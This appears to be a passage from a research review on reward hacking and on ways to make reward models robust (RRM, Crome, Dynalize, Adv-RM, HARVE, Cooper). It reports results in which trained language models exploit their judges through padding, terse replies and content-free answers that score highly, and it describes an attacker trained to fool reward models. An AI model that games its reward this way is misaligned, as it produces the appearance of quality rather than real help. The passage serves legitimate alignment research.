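| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

With all three judges, the results got worse as the number of answers to choose from (N) increased. Between N = 2 and N = 32, harmful compliance rose by 9.4 points with the plain judge and by 7.2 with Crome, about a quarter less. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 7.4% to 5.8% with the plain judge, which suggests that the judges favour answers that comply. Crome's training reduced that preference but did not remove it, even though Crome was almost ten points more accurate than the plain judge on RewardBench's safety questions.

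RRM's own experiments gave more encouraging results for larger N. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The length-adjusted win rate corrects for the judging model's bias towards long answers.

| Judge and N | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, N = 8 | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| RRM, N = 8 | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
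| Plain, N = 64 | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| RRM, N = 64 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |

Increasing the number of samples from eight to 64 raised RRM's length-adjusted win rate by 15 points and the plain judge's by less than four. The unadjusted gains were much closer, at ten and seven points. Much of the evidence for RRM therefore depends on a measure that does not reward the plain judge's main bias.

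Liu and colleagues also planted a bias. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then added the same words at random to the answers that the judges had to choose between. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the plain judge did, even though the researchers never specified which phrase it should ignore. The phrase adds nothing to an answer, so the experiment tests how the judges treat a neutral difference when they select answers.

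The RRM paper used the judges to train language models as well as to select answers. Gemma 2 9B wrote five answers to each prompt, the judge compared all ten pairs, and direct preference optimization trained the model to prefer the best answer to the worst. The length-adjusted win rate was 33.5% with the plain judge, 48.3% with ODIN, which scores length separately, and 52.5% with RRM. Dropping the ties lowered RRM's figure only to 51.7%. Ties probably matter less for RRM than for Crome because long answers already lose often in RRM's other new comparisons.

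Srivastava and colleagues also found gains from direct preference optimization with Crome. This kind of training changes the model more than selection does, but in RRM's version the judge compares answers that the model wrote before training began. The model therefore gets no reward for new tricks it might discover during training, whereas in reinforcement learning it would.

### Retraining a judge on its known exploits

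Baldo and colleagues ran full reinforcement learning and then checked whether better training data would have prevented the hacking. Their main method, Dynalize, does not change the reward model. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and can write one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model checks each reply for the listed habits, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5.

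In the counselling task, this produced a list of 20 penalties. When the model was trained without them, over 90% of its final replies showed at least one of the listed habits, and the average reply showed more than four. The final MindEval score was 3.80 with the penalties, compared with 3.37 without them. The language model that wrote the penalties was also MindEval's judge, but late in training the gap was at least as large with two other judges.

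The researchers used the list and the replies to correct the reward model itself. For the better answer in each new pair, they chose a reply that showed none of the habits and that the original reward model scored in the top quarter. For the worse answer, they chose a reply to the same prompt that showed at least one of the habits. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model.

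The judge trained with the targeted data was 78.61% accurate on the test set, compared with 78.48% for the original. When a counsellor was trained against it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Neither the targeted data nor the judge's test-set accuracy prevented the decline.

Baldo and colleagues report that the model's new exploits were mostly different from the old ones, but the published lists only partly support this. At least six of the 15 new penalties closely resemble earlier ones, including those for asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before a question, and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion at length. So retraining seems to have failed both to remove the reward for some known habits and to prevent new ones.

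One of the new habits was closing a conversation with a bare "Night." Most of the original penalties were for padding, so the extra pairs may have taught the reward model to score short replies too highly. The study did not test this explanation, but it would be the same kind of overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw with lists.

These were natural replies to the same prompt, and they differed in much more than the listed habit. The experiment is therefore evidence about targeted training data in general, and it leaves open whether strict minimal pairs would remove a listed habit more cleanly. The preferred replies also had to score highly under the original reward model, so any bias missing from the list could carry over to the new one. Minimal pairs could avoid this drawback, but they would not solve the problem of new exploits, because an editor can only make pairs for habits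 that somebody has noticed.

### Searching for errors in advance

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had a language model look for exploits before the real training began. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, whose reward for an answer is

R₁ − λR₂

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. The formula applies only if R₁ is higher than the average for the model's ordinary answers; otherwise, the attacker receives a much lower reward. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the first reward model scores highly and the second scores very low.

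Disagreement between two reward models is a useful sign of poor quality only in extreme cases. In an experiment where a larger reward model stood in for true quality, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacker's answers.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models of the time. Human evaluators confirmed that the attacker's answer was worse than the one it outscored in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Some of these higher-scoring answers had almost no useful content. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded in only 13–20% of cases. An attack counted as successful only if the new answer was also worse, and swapping synonyms rarely makes an answer much worse, so the low success rate does not show that rewording leaves scores unchanged. It does suggest that some of the most serious errors occur on answers very different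 from ordinary ones, which small edits to good answers would not produce.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with better-than-average ordinary ones and retrained it from scratch. They then attacked the new reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

A language model trained against the repaired judge stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary judge. On RewardBench, the two judges scored 84.0% and 83.3%, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would hardly have noticed the benefit of the repair. RRM also did well, although training with it was less stable. The repair and RRM can be used together.

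Adv-RM postpones reward hacking more than it raises the best result a model can reach. In the experiment with a stand-in for true quality, peak performance improved only slightly. Using many more than 1,000 of the attacker's answers worsened the results, probably because the answers were too similar. The method takes three times as much computation as ordinary training, and it misses any error that both reward models share.

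The results are compatible with those of Baldo and colleagues, who checked whether hacking still occurred after one round of retraining and found that it did. The sources of the errors also differ. Adv-RM uses an attacker built to fool the judge as badly as possible, while Baldo and colleagues collected habits that had emerged in normal training, many of them harmless in a single reply. A second reward model may not penalise such habits.

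Other methods search with less computation. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) build each answer one token at a time. To find good answers that the reward model underrates, they take the most likely next tokens from a language model that gives good answers and favour those that lower the reward. To find bad answers that it overrates, they do the same with a language model trained on flipped preferences, but favour tokens that raise the reward. They apply this to the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model fits best, keep the answers it ranks wrongly, and retrain it.

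They compared the search with a method that asks a language model to change named attributes of an answer, much as editors do when making minimal pairs. That method found bad answers that the reward model overrated but failed to find good answers that the reward model underrated. After retraining, their reward models were on average more robust than RRM to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings. Language models selected or trained with these reward models kept their quality, but this result is weaker than showing that the language models could train for longer without reward hacking.

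*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to the answers it picks from several samples, so that its scores err on the low side for the answers that optimisation would find.

Matched answers can also help correct a judge without retraining. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one that shows a known form of reward hacking. A reward model calculates its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal representation of an answer. The method uses a small set of pairs to find the directions in which hacked answers differ from good ones. It then removes the part of the weights that points in those directions, so moving an answer's representation along them no longer changes its score. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did. Any quality feature that lies along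 the same directions would also lose its influence, although the reward models kept their general accuracy.

### Making flaw pairs during training

The most direct test of the hacking claim would be to run long reinforcement learning against a judge trained on strict minimal pairs. Kim, Oh and Lee came fairly close, since their judge learned partly from flaw pairs and then supplied the rewards for training a language model. But they chose length as the bias in advance, so their success provides little evidence about exploits nobody expected.

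*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) creates flaw pairs throughout reinforcement learning instead of preparing them all in advance. The task is mathematics, and the reward model sees a reference answer along with the language model's solution. At each step, the language model writes several solutions to a problem and is trained on the reward model's scores for them. A rule-based program then picks a solution it recognises as correct, and a second language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model trains on this pair with the Bradley–Terry loss before the next step.

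The correct half of each pair therefore comes from the model in its current state. If the model drifts towards a certain style, the correct solution and its flawed copy are both likely to have that style, and the reward model has to tell them apart by something else. DynaCF showed that a judge's biases change during training, and this helps with that problem.

The program is more reliable when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct (345 of 360), but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions (345 of 549), mostly because it could not read the format of the rest. The program also checks the flawed copies, and it could reject one because the edit changed the format rather than the answer. This risk is lower than in the preliminary test, because the program could read the original solution and a careful edit would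 keep the same format.

Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduced reward hacking and led to better results than training with a fixed reward model or with the program alone. The average accuracy gain was small, at 0.54 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a task where a program can already confirm many answers. No comparable program could choose the correct half of a pair in counselling or fiction.

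The rewrites also have to change both the reasoning and the final answer, so they may not be minimal. Unlike ordinary training, Cooper keeps updating its reward model and trains it on flaw pairs. Hong and colleagues credit the continual updates. One could test what the flaw pairs contribute by updating the reward model just as often on correct and incorrect solutions that the language model wrote independently of each other.
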